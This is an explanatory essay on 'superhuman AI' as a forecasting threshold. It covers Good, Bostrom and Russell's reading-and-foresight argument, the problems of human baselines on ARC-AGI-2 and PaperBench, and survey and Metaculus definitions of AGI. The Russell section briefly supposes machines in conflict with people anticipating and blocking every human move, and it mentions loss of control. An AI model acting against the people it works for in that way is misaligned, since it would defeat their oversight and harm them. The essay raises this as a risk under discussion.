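# Superhuman AI as a threshold in forecasting, and what being better than humans at mathematics, reading and prediction would require

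## The idea of a machine that has read everything and looks further ahead

In most forecasts about artificial intelligence, "superhuman AI" means a machine that outperforms people at intellectual work in general, not only at specific tasks such as chess or long division. Forecasters estimate when it will arrive. Some AI companies have safety policies that become stricter when AI reaches stated levels of ability, and much of the worry about losing control of AI concerns what happens once a machine is cleverer than its makers. The British statistician I. J. Good described such a machine as early as 1965. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 in terms that many writers have since adopted, and in 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that superhuman AI would follow fairly directly once machines could read.

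### Some terms

Most of the AI systems now in the news are language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text by making it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a word and adjusting the numbers when it is wrong. They usually then train it further to follow instructions and to work through problems whose answers a computer can check.

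A benchmark is a set of tasks, fixed or updated, that researchers use to score and compare systems, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. A model is rarely tested without a harness, the software that supplies search, memory, tools and repeated attempts. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses, so a benchmark score measures the model and its harness together.

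Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions differ, so two forecasts of "AGI" may well be about different events. Superintelligence is a stronger notion that goes back to I. J. Good.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is close to the highest threshold possible, since the machine must beat the cleverest person at every intellectual activity by a wide margin.

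The definition became famous because of the argument Good drew from it. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats every human at every such activity can design a better machine than any person could. That better machine can then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. He thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. That is too strong, because the definition alone cannot rule out that each improvement might be harder to find than the one before.

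Good also attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People sometimes omit this condition when they repeat the line. The quotation on organism.earth's page *All quotes from Irving John Good* ends just before it. Vernor Vinge included it when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay that uses "singularity" to mean the arrival of minds greater than ours and the upheaval that would follow.

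Good's guesses about how and when an ultraintelligent machine would be built were only partly right. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which looks fairly accurate now that the leading systems are neural networks, though they run as software on ordinary chips. He also thought its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and he devoted much of the paper to a theory of how groups of brain cells carry meaning. Developers built language models without such a theory. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century.

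Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* is a little looser. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, which leaves room for a few things that people still do better. A chess program does not qualify however well it plays, because chess is only one domain. Shorter definitions leave out much of this. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, a Physics Today review of Russell's later book, describes artificial superintelligence as a technology that would surpass the intellectual capabilities of humans. It omits "greatly" and does not mention domains. Someone using that wording could announce the arrival of superintelligence years before someone using Bostrom's. Since September 2026, US politicians have also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, which is not the sense used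 here.

### Russell's argument

Good and Bostrom both define the finished system, which gives an observer little to check while AI is still developing. Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author with Peter Norvig of the standard textbook on AI, instead described a route to it through two abilities, reading and looking ahead.

He gave the argument in about half a minute of a TED talk in April 2017. A year earlier AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest players of the board game Go. Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, started from that match and asked what would happen when machines left the board for the real world, which is far bigger, more complicated and less visible, but in his view "still a decision problem". Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

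1. Machines will come to read with understanding.
2. Very soon after that, they will have read everything that people have ever written.
3. They will be able to look further ahead than people can, as they already do in Go.
4. More information and longer foresight yield better decisions in the real world.

Hence machines will make better decisions in the real world than people do.

When Russell spoke, machines did not read with understanding, as he said himself, citing Noriko Arai, another speaker at the conference. So no machine had read everything in the sense he meant, however much text it had processed. Machines looked further ahead than humans only in Go and a few other games. The claim about decisions concerned machines that nobody had built, so nobody could have tested it. The sections below test each of these premises against the evidence up to late 2026.

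The 2017 talk leaves out most of the reasoning, which Russell (2019) supplies in *Human Compatible*. The book strengthens the argument in places and adds conditions that were not in the talk.

### Reading

In 2019 Russell still judged that language technology was not up to reading and understanding millions of books. IBM's Watson had beaten two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it could only extract simple information from clearly stated facts. It could not answer questions that needed long chains of reasoning across several sources. His example of a task well out of reach was to read every available document up to the end of 1973 and assess, with explanations, how the impeachment process against President Nixon would probably turn out. This is a nice test because it demands reading and prediction at once. (It would need a fresh scandal today, since any large language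 model has the outcome of Watergate somewhere in its training text.)

Russell traced the difficulty to a circular dependency, in which reading requires knowledge and knowledge comes largely from reading. In practice, errors accumulated when systems learned a little from easy text and used it to read harder text. The Never-Ending Language Learning project at Carnegie Mellon University collected more than 120 million beliefs from English web pages between 2010 and 2018. The system had confidence in only 3 percent of them, and human experts regularly had to remove nonsense such as "Nepal is a country also known as United States". Russell suspected that no single breakthrough would reverse this pattern, and that supplying a good deal of hand-coded knowledge at the start would help.

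Developers of language models mostly skipped hand-coding and trained their systems on far more text. How well those systems understand what they read is an empirical question.

Once a machine can read well, reading everything is mainly a matter of scale. Russell estimated that a person can read and understand about one book a week. At that rate, one person would need nearly three million years to read the roughly 150 million books that exist. A machine could read them all in a few hours, because different processors can read different books at the same time and the owner can always add more chips.

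Russell also argued that a machine would escape a weakness of human organisations, in which each person holds part of the information and everyone spends their time in meetings trying to pass it on. He thought it possible that biologists already have enough experimental evidence to devise a cure for cancer but have not put it together. Reading all the evidence would not be enough to do that. If a thousand processors each read their own share of the library, someone or something still has to notice that a remark in one book bears on a puzzle in another. Russell's argument therefore requires machines that can connect what they have read, as well as read everything.

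### Looking ahead

The talk and the book differ most on foresight. According to the talk, machines have already shown foresight in Go, and a listener could easily take the premise as half proved. In the book, Russell explains why AlphaGo's way of looking ahead cannot work outside the game.

For each move, AlphaGo performs millions or billions of small computations. Each one adds a branch to a tree of possible continuations and evaluates the position at the end of that branch. The program chooses which branches to explore next by estimating which will most improve its choice of move. Russell estimates that Lee Sedol probably managed no more than a few thousand units of thought per move, but of many more kinds. They included splitting the board into smaller contests, setting goals such as keeping one group of stones alive, and ruling out whole classes of moves at once. AlphaGo's method suits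 a game in which decisions play out over tens of steps and the rules fix exactly what each move does. Decisions in the real world can stretch over billions of elementary steps, with an almost unlimited choice of action at each.

People plan in large pieces. Russell estimated that doing a PhD takes something like a trillion separate muscle commands, and nobody plans it at that level. They think in actions such as "apply for a visa" or "buy a plane ticket", which they get ready-made from language and culture, and fill in the details as the time approaches. In 2019 algorithms could already plan with such high-level actions if a human provided them, but they had no method for inventing the actions themselves. Engineers could train a robot to stand up by rewarding it for raising its head, but the idea of standing then came from the engineers. Russell wanted a robot that starts with only its motors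 and discovers that standing up is useful.

He considered this the most important step still needed for human-level AI. He also suspected that it could come at any moment, from a new combination of existing ideas. He expected that once machines had it, their advantage at chess and Go would carry over to other fields, such as proving new and useful mathematical theorems and making decisions in the real world.

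The foresight premise contains two claims. The first, about search in a closed game, was true by 2017, but the second, about planning in an open world, depended by Russell's own account on an invention that nobody had yet made.

### From foresight to decisions

Russell wrote that more information and longer foresight "lead inevitably to better real-world decisions". In a conflict with people, machines with both advantages would anticipate and block every human move, as happened to Garry Kasparov at chess and Lee Sedol at Go. Russell's use of "inevitably" depends on his definition of intelligence. He calls a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, and knowing more and seeing further both help it do that.

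Reading everything and looking further ahead would help a machine only up to a point. Russell warned against assuming that superintelligent machines would be omniscient. To know the future perfectly, a machine would need to know the exact present state of the world, itself included, and simulate it much faster than real time. Experiments also take time. To learn whether a drug cures a cancer in an animal, a human or machine scientist must either inject the drug and wait several weeks or run a simulation, which would require some biological knowledge that nobody yet has.

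Another limit is understanding people. We understand one another partly by using our own brains as a model. Someone who has hit a thumb with a hammer, for example, knows how it feels to anyone else. A machine has to work from outward behaviour and the scientific literature, and Russell expected it to take longer to match our understanding of people than to acquire most other abilities. If he was right, this matters a great deal for prediction, because many forecasting questions, such as those about elections, wars or prices, are about what people will do. But Russell also pointed out in his talk that most of what humans have written is about people doing things and other people getting upset about it, so a machine that had read everything would have plenty to learn from.

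"Better" in the conclusion means better at achieving an objective, and the objective may be a bad one. Most of Russell's talk is about this danger. King Midas, for example, got exactly what he asked for and starved. A machine that decides better than people do, in Russell's sense, could be very good or very bad for them.

### Dates and opponents

Nobody has reliably predicted when these events would happen. Good's forecast for ultraintelligence was too early, while some forecasts for Go were too late. Some experts had predicted that no program would beat the leading players until 2097, if ever, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie, the reigning champion, in 2017. Physics Today recounts that Russell once told a private meeting he loosely expected superintelligent AI within his children's lifetime. In *Human Compatible* he wrote that several breakthroughs had to come first and that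 success in the next few years was quite unlikely. He also warned that breakthroughs can come unexpectedly, using an example from nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction.

Part of the trouble with the dates is that Russell keeps changing whom he means by "we". When he writes about books, he compares the machine with one person who has a week to spare. When he writes about conflict, he compares it with Kasparov and Lee Sedol, who were the best in the world at what they did. Elsewhere he imagines many copies of the machine connected as people in an organisation are, and compares them with the kind of institution that put astronauts on the Moon. A machine might outread any single person long before it could make better decisions than a space agency.

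## What "better than humans" means: compared with whom, by how much, and under what conditions

A claim that a machine is better than "us" leaves out most of what anyone would need to check it. Russell's shifting "we" is only one of the gaps. Someone who makes the claim has to fix five things before it can be true or false:

1. The comparator, meaning the people the system is up against. They could be average adults, experts, the best individual alive or a team with tools.
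2. The margin, or how far ahead of them the system is.
3. Coverage, the share of task classes on which it is ahead.
4. Reliability, or how consistently it succeeds when it repeats the task.
5. Resources, which are the time, money and tools each side may use.

A pocket calculator is far better than anyone who has ever lived at multiplying ten-digit numbers. It is cheap and almost never makes a mistake, but it can do only a narrow range of tasks. Few people would call it superhuman without adding "at arithmetic". People drop that qualification more easily for language models, whose abilities are much broader and whose limits are harder to see.

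Reliability is easy to overlook because most benchmarks report an average. Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a task and a person succeeds on 95%. If the system gets two tries and the person gets one, the system has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once, slightly better than the person's. If the job is to succeed ten times in a row, the person manages it about 60% of the time and the system about 11%. These figures assume that failures are independent, which is often untrue in practice. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that the same system can produce wildly different results when it repeats a task, particularly if the task has many steps.

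### A scale for one class of tasks

For a single class of tasks, five levels cover most of what people want to say:

- Subhuman: worse than most people.
- Par-human: roughly as good as most people, ahead in some places and behind in others.
- Weakly superhuman: ahead of everyone most of the time, and ahead of most people all of the time.
- Strongly superhuman: ahead of everyone by a significant margin.
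- Optimal: as good as it is possible to be.

The last level, "optimal", is needed for tasks like noughts and crosses. Two players who make no mistakes always draw, and most adults can learn to play this well in an afternoon. A machine of unlimited intelligence would also draw with them. On margin alone it would rank as par-human, and it would fail Good's definition because it would not far surpass them at this game. Forecasting a fair coin is similar, since nobody can do better than to say 50%. With "optimal" on the scale, a superintelligence can be defined as a system that is, in every cognitive domain, either strongly superhuman or optimal.

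The scale has a gap between par-human and weakly superhuman. A system that always beats 95% of people and always loses to the other 5% is too good to be par-human, but it never beats everyone, so it is not weakly superhuman either. Many claims about current AI fall into this gap. It is usually clearer to name the comparison group and say that the system is superhuman relative to that group.

### One benchmark and several kinds of human

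ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, shows how much the meaning of "better than humans" depends on whom the AI is compared with. Each puzzle gives a few worked examples in which an unstated rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge.

For *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 volunteers. They worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions and earned a fee of $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The designers then limited the scored sets to puzzles that at least two people had solved. No recorded background factor, including occupation, programming skill and mathematical training, clearly predicted who did well.

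*New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that humans averaged 60% when the benchmark launched in March 2025, at a cost of $17 per task. But the benchmark's leaderboard lists the "human panel" at 100%, because every puzzle had been solved by at least two people. Both figures can be right. If three people attempt three puzzles and each misses a different one, their average is 67%, but every puzzle has two solvers, so the panel scores 100%.

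"The human average" on ARC-AGI-2 also depends on which puzzles are counted. *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI scores should be compared with a human average of about 53% or lower. AI scores on the leaderboard come from a semi-private set of 120 puzzles. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each of those puzzles solved it. The higher averages include easier puzzles from the public training set.

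| What the figure counts | Human score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Test grids attempted in the trials, including many the designers later dropped | 62% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Test grids attempted, after selection | 66% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Average by puzzle, after selection | 75% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Average at launch, on a set of puzzles that is not clear | 60% | Johnivan |
| Estimated average on the 120 semi-private puzzles | 53% or lower | LessWrong post |
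| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% | Chollet and colleagues |

In May 2025 the best models that Chollet and colleagues listed scored 3%, which the researchers regarded as noise. The LessWrong post records 52.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, about level with its estimate for the average volunteer, and later 85% for Google's Gemini Deep Think. Newer models have probably scored higher. A score of 85% is well above every version of the human average but below the panel's score, so the same data can support or undercut calling the system superhuman, depending on which comparison is used.

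The trials could not show how well the best volunteer would have done on the full semi-private set, because the average volunteer tried about 33 test grids out of a pool of 1,848. So far as the post's author knows, nobody has ever scored 100% on that set.

The designers guaranteed the panel's 100% score when they discarded the puzzles that the panel had failed. The score also reflects some luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least two people in a group of nine solve it is about 26%, so roughly a quarter of such puzzles would get through the filter. Since no machine can score above 100%, AI can at most tie with the panel on this benchmark, however good it becomes.

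On the other hand, the averages may be too low. Volunteers had 90 minutes and earned money for each solution, so they had an incentive to skip anything that looked hard.

The human score listed for the earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, is that of one capable person. Two people tried its private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the leaderboard uses the 98%. The designers of the new benchmark made it harder for people, yet its human score is 100%. That score comes from a filtered group, so it isn't directly comparable with one person's 98%. Ordinary crowd workers averaged 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set, as the LessWrong post notes. But in *H-ARC* (2024), an independent test of human performance, ten people tried each public puzzle, with three attempts each, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person.

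The people an AI might be compared with differ just as much in forecasting skill. A typical member of the public is much less accurate than a superforecaster, someone selected for a record of unusually accurate predictions.

### How far ahead, and how sure

After choosing whom to compare a system with, we need to say how far ahead it is. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a formula for this. The paper sets out a ladder of AI levels with superintelligence at the top, inspired by a scale that ranks civilisations by the energy they can extract. To reach the top level, a system must, among other conditions, outperform teams of human experts on at least 95% of task families (or on all of them, on a strict reading). The experts work on the same tasks as the system, with the same infrastructure and price caps.

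For each family, Chojecki computes what he calls a standardized margin:

m = (AI mean − human mean) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of tasks in the family, and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the AI's score and the experts' score on each task, which measures how much those differences vary from task to task. Dividing s by the square root of n gives the standard error, roughly how much the average difference would vary by chance with a different set of tasks. Chojecki suggests that a system passes when m is at least 2, which corresponds to about 95% confidence that the difference is not zero.

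Suppose the AI averages 0.82 and the experts 0.78, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s is 0.2. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.2 / 10 = 0.02, so m = 0.04 / 0.02 = 2 and the system passes. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 0.2 / 5 = 0.04, so m = 1 and the system fails despite having the same lead.

| Number of tasks | Standard error | m for a lead of 0.04 | Smallest lead that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
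| 5 | 0.089 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 2,500 | 0.004 | 10 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 20 | 0.004 |

Chojecki allows families of as few as five tasks. A system needs a lead of 0.18 to pass a family of that size, but only 0.004 to pass one with 10,000 tasks. Despite its name, then, m measures how sure we are that there is a lead rather than how large the lead is, and anyone can raise it by adding tasks. A system could pass in every family while being only trivially better than the experts in each, so m ≥ 2 does not capture the "greatly" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

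A failed test is just as easy to misread. With 25 tasks, the results in the example are compatible with the AI being anywhere from 0.04 behind to 0.12 ahead. This is parity only in the weak sense that the data don't show which side is better, so it would be wrong to announce that AI and experts are equal.

The solution is to report the lead itself with a range around it, such as 0.04, probably between 0 and 0.08. Dividing the lead by s instead of by the standard error allows comparison across tests with different scoring. In the example, this gives 0.2 regardless of the number of tasks, and most statisticians would call that a small difference.

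The formula has another weakness that more tasks cannot fix, because it counts only tasks and not people. If the organisers happen to recruit a weak team of experts, the human mean drops in every family and m goes up. Adding tasks then makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### Who the humans are

The humans in these comparisons are often whoever was easy to recruit. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) mention graduate students, collaborators and crowd workers. They also cite a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues, which found small or convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and results reported without uncertainty estimates. Any of these problems can reverse a close result. A four-point lead means little if the human score comes from six people the researchers knew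 and could be off by ten points.

Similar complaints are older than the current models. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims of superhuman performance in natural-language understanding, the part of AI concerned with making sense of text. It concluded that the benchmarks either favoured the systems or made the comparison unfair, so there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman. It added that there was no proper evidence for the opposite claim either. Sceptics sometimes forget that a bad baseline leaves the question open.

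*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reports on what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers who compare a model with humans to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to report any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. Readers can use the same list to check almost any headline about superhuman AI.

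For many language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, the "correct" answers are whatever human annotators wrote down. A machine that is better than the annotators loses a point each time it disagrees with one of their mistakes. If each annotator is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect machine would score only 90% against one annotator's answers, which is no better than the annotator's own accuracy.

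*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) offers a way round this, a theory for using imperfect human answers to estimate accuracy against the unseen truth. In the example above, if the annotators' errors are independent, two annotators agree with each other on 82% of questions (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong), but the perfect machine agrees with each of them on 90%. A machine that agrees with people more than they agree with each other may well be more accurate than they are. The paper applied its theory to large language benchmarks and found that, under its assumptions, several recent models were superhuman with high probability. The assumptions matter a lot, because if annotators share a misconception, a machine that has learned it from them will also agree with them very well.

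In one recent proposal, Burnell and colleagues would compare AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. People and systems would work under the same conditions, including instructions, answer format and access to tools, on tasks that developers have not seen. The framework divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and places the system in the human distribution for each one. The resulting profile might show that a system beats 99% of the sample at reasoning but only 30% at learning.

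This is a sensible baseline for "better than most educated adults", but it reveals little about the best people. In a sample of 1,000, the top 1% is ten people, and the sample will almost certainly lack a one-in-a-million talent. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability, and would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. They considered requiring a system to match the highest score in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

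Romero and colleagues go further and compare AI with the whole world's population. They want to replace benchmark scores with a separate scale for each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, based on how few people would succeed at each level. If p is the share of people who would answer a question correctly, the question's level is −log(p). They estimate the base of the logarithm separately for each ability. With base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. A system's level on an ability then means the same thing whichever test produced it. In their first calibration, current AI ranks higher relative to people on knowledge than on the other abilities.

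Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues instead take results from existing tests, such as the PISA surveys of school pupils, and ask a language model to estimate how the rest of the world would have done. They checked the method by using a subgroup's results to predict those of the whole group of test-takers, and report low errors for the best version. This is encouraging, but everyone in the check had taken a test, so how well the method works for adults who left school decades ago is unknown.

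The choice of population also affects the result. Educated adults do better on most such tests than the world population as a whole, so the same machine would look more superhuman on the scale of Romero and colleagues, which uses the world population, than on that of Burnell and colleagues, which uses educated adults.

### Time, money and tools

Whether AI or humans do better can also depend on how long they have to work. The clearest example is *PaperBench*, an OpenAI benchmark that is now outdated as a measure of AI. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch by writing the code, running the experiments and reproducing the results. For a human baseline, they recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers.

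OpenAI's model o1 led in the early hours. It wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. The humans started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and overtook it after about 24 hours. On the three papers for which a full comparison was possible, the humans scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1. If the organisers had stopped the test after a few hours, they could have reported that AI outperforms PhDs at replicating research.

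Starace and colleagues report that the 41.4% is the best of three human attempts, while the figures for o1 average several runs. Participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about and were free to use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The finding that "models do not yet outperform the human baseline" therefore compares models with the best of three specialists who had access to AI assistance. A model could have scored below that baseline and still have beaten most people who work in the field.

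Money can matter as much as time. Chollet and colleagues recount that in late 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. A passer-by could solve such a puzzle for a few dollars, so at the higher price the system could be called superhuman only if price was ignored. Prices fell quickly. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 at $1.90 per task, well below what the volunteers earned for each task they solved.

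A model's score can also depend on the harness, which is the software around the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that measures how efficiently a system learns to act in unfamiliar environments. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's own Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With a different harness, called the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as specialised software that rival developers cannot use. It also reports that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient action on 96% of levels.

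Burnell and colleagues compare the problem to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they now have a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use and because developers often don't disclose enough for anyone to separate the parts. This seems right for most purposes, provided the humans get equivalent help, but equivalent help is hard to define. A notebook for the human is a fair match for a memory file for the model, but no human can run a thousand copies of themselves and pick the best answer.

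### Whether people are the right yardstick

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) notes some critics' objection that human and computer performance are incomparable, and that comparing them reflects "a narcissistic human tendency to view ourselves as the gold standard". The paper takes the milder view that comparison can make sense if people and algorithms work under similar conditions, and that it would be more coherent if models could signal that they do not know an answer, as people can.

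Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that evaluations should measure how much more a person or team achieves with an AI than without it. In their view, researchers tend to consider a problem solved when a machine working alone beats a human working alone. Developers build what benchmarks reward, so these contests steer them towards replacing workers. The contests also leave out abilities that a good colleague needs, such as asking a useful question or admitting doubt. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which improving an AI's own accuracy made the human-AI team perform worse, because people could no longer predict when the AI would be wrong.

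This is persuasive advice on what to build, but the older comparison is still needed, and Kulveit and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They keep standalone tests for basic screening of capabilities because such tests are fast and cheap, and they say that these tests measure something different from team tests.

A forecast that AI will pass some level by 2029 needs a level that stays fixed until then. People who work with AI are a poor reference because they improve whenever the AI does. Romero and colleagues reject a population of AI models as the reference for their scales because it is too volatile at the present pace of progress. They keep humans because the comparison shows when AI can take over tasks that people now do, and because policymakers and the public have some intuition for what people can do.

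A metre is arbitrary too, as Romero and colleagues point out, and it works because everyone agreed on it. A threshold such as "more accurate than 99% of adults with a secondary education, on unseen problems, with an hour for each and no AI assistance" would also be arbitrary, but if forecasters agreed on it, their predictions of when AI will cross it would refer to the same event. The human baseline will also change somewhat. If people come to rely on AI for reading and arithmetic, unaided adults may get worse at both, and a machine could then become superhuman by that standard without improving.

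## How a level of ability becomes a threshold that can be forecast

Suppose a group of forecasters gives superhuman AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. To check the forecast later, they need to agree on whom the AI has to beat, what observable event would count as its arrival, and how to decide whether that event has happened. The date is worth knowing only if the event would change the world or someone has promised to act when it happens.

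A threshold can meet these requirements and still be a poor measure of ability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which OpenAI achieves AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants could more or less settle whether that has happened, and a good deal of money depends on it, but moderately useful software with a billion paying customers could pass. Under OpenAI's charter, by contrast, AGI means highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most work of economic value. This wording concerns ability, but it doesn't specify which people, how to add up the work, or who decides.

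### Two wordings, decades apart

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times. For the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, defined two events:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
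- Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

In both cases, respondents were asked to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers have adopted.

An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI to have arrived by any given date. But the researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116.

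The gap appears in more than one year's survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2017 paper on the first survey, put full automation 122 years away. The survey's fourth edition came out in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives its main results.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
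|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The answers in the last row are older than their publication date suggests, since AI Impacts collected them in December 2024. They came from 1,580 researchers after exclusions, at a response rate of 10%. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the team sampled from.

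Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make people more cautious than thinking about "every task". Some respondents may also have thought that "occupation" included physical work but "task" did not, or have answered about when machines would be adopted, despite the instructions.

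A smaller change in wording also moved the dates. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities and named the year by which HLMI was that likely to arrive, while the other half saw fixed years and estimated the probability of HLMI by each one. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the 2023 answers on HLMI and full automation and gets a median of 2073. If the two wordings describe different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either one. The reanalysis reaches an 80% chance at 2103, whereas the older method gave 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for full automation. Pooling alone could not produce a date earlier than both, so part of the difference comes from how the analyst fitted and combined the individual answers. The reanalysis also finds that the HLMI date has been reported far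 more widely than the later full-automation date.

The surveys are still useful despite this. In *FAQ*, a post on their methods, Grace explains that her team noticed early on that wording affected the answers and has kept all the wordings since, so that readers can see how large the effect is. She treats the results as rough estimates. Since 2022 both dates have moved earlier in each edition, so the surveys are better evidence of how AI researchers' views have changed than of when the predicted events will happen.

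HLMI doesn't always mean the same thing. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it stands for "human-level machine intelligence" and means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Unlike the survey's definition, this one doesn't include physical work or require the AI to be cheaper. The forecasters gave a median of 2030, but that date and the survey's 2042 are for different events.

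### Questions that somebody can settle

Nobody will be able to mark the AI Impacts answers right or wrong with much confidence, because a thing can be feasible without anyone doing it. Metaculus, a website on which people post and update probability forecasts, writes its questions so that they can eventually close. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* defines the event by four tests, which the question's author considered easy for a typical college-educated person:

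1. Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which mostly involves working out what a pronoun refers to.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data.
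4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

One "unified" system has to do all four, so a developer cannot qualify by combining four specialist programs. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author picks two AI experts and the three of them vote.

Metaculus now calls this event "weakly general AI", which is a sensible name because a developer could train a single model specifically for the four tests and pass with little general ability. A model that proves new theorems could also fail because its training text contained more than ten old SAT papers, or because nobody had let it play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

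Metaculus also has a harder question about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of it on a prediction market, has these criteria:

1. Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine.
2. Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic hardware.
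3. Average 90% on a large set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject.
4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting only one answer to each.

"At least some humans" can do each of these, which is a looser standard than "typical college-educated". The question closes when someone demonstrates such a system, when its developers credibly and confidently state that they have one, or when a committee of three votes that it exists. The second route gives a good deal of power to companies that would like to announce AGI, although they would have to state that their system can do every task, including assembling the model Ferrari.

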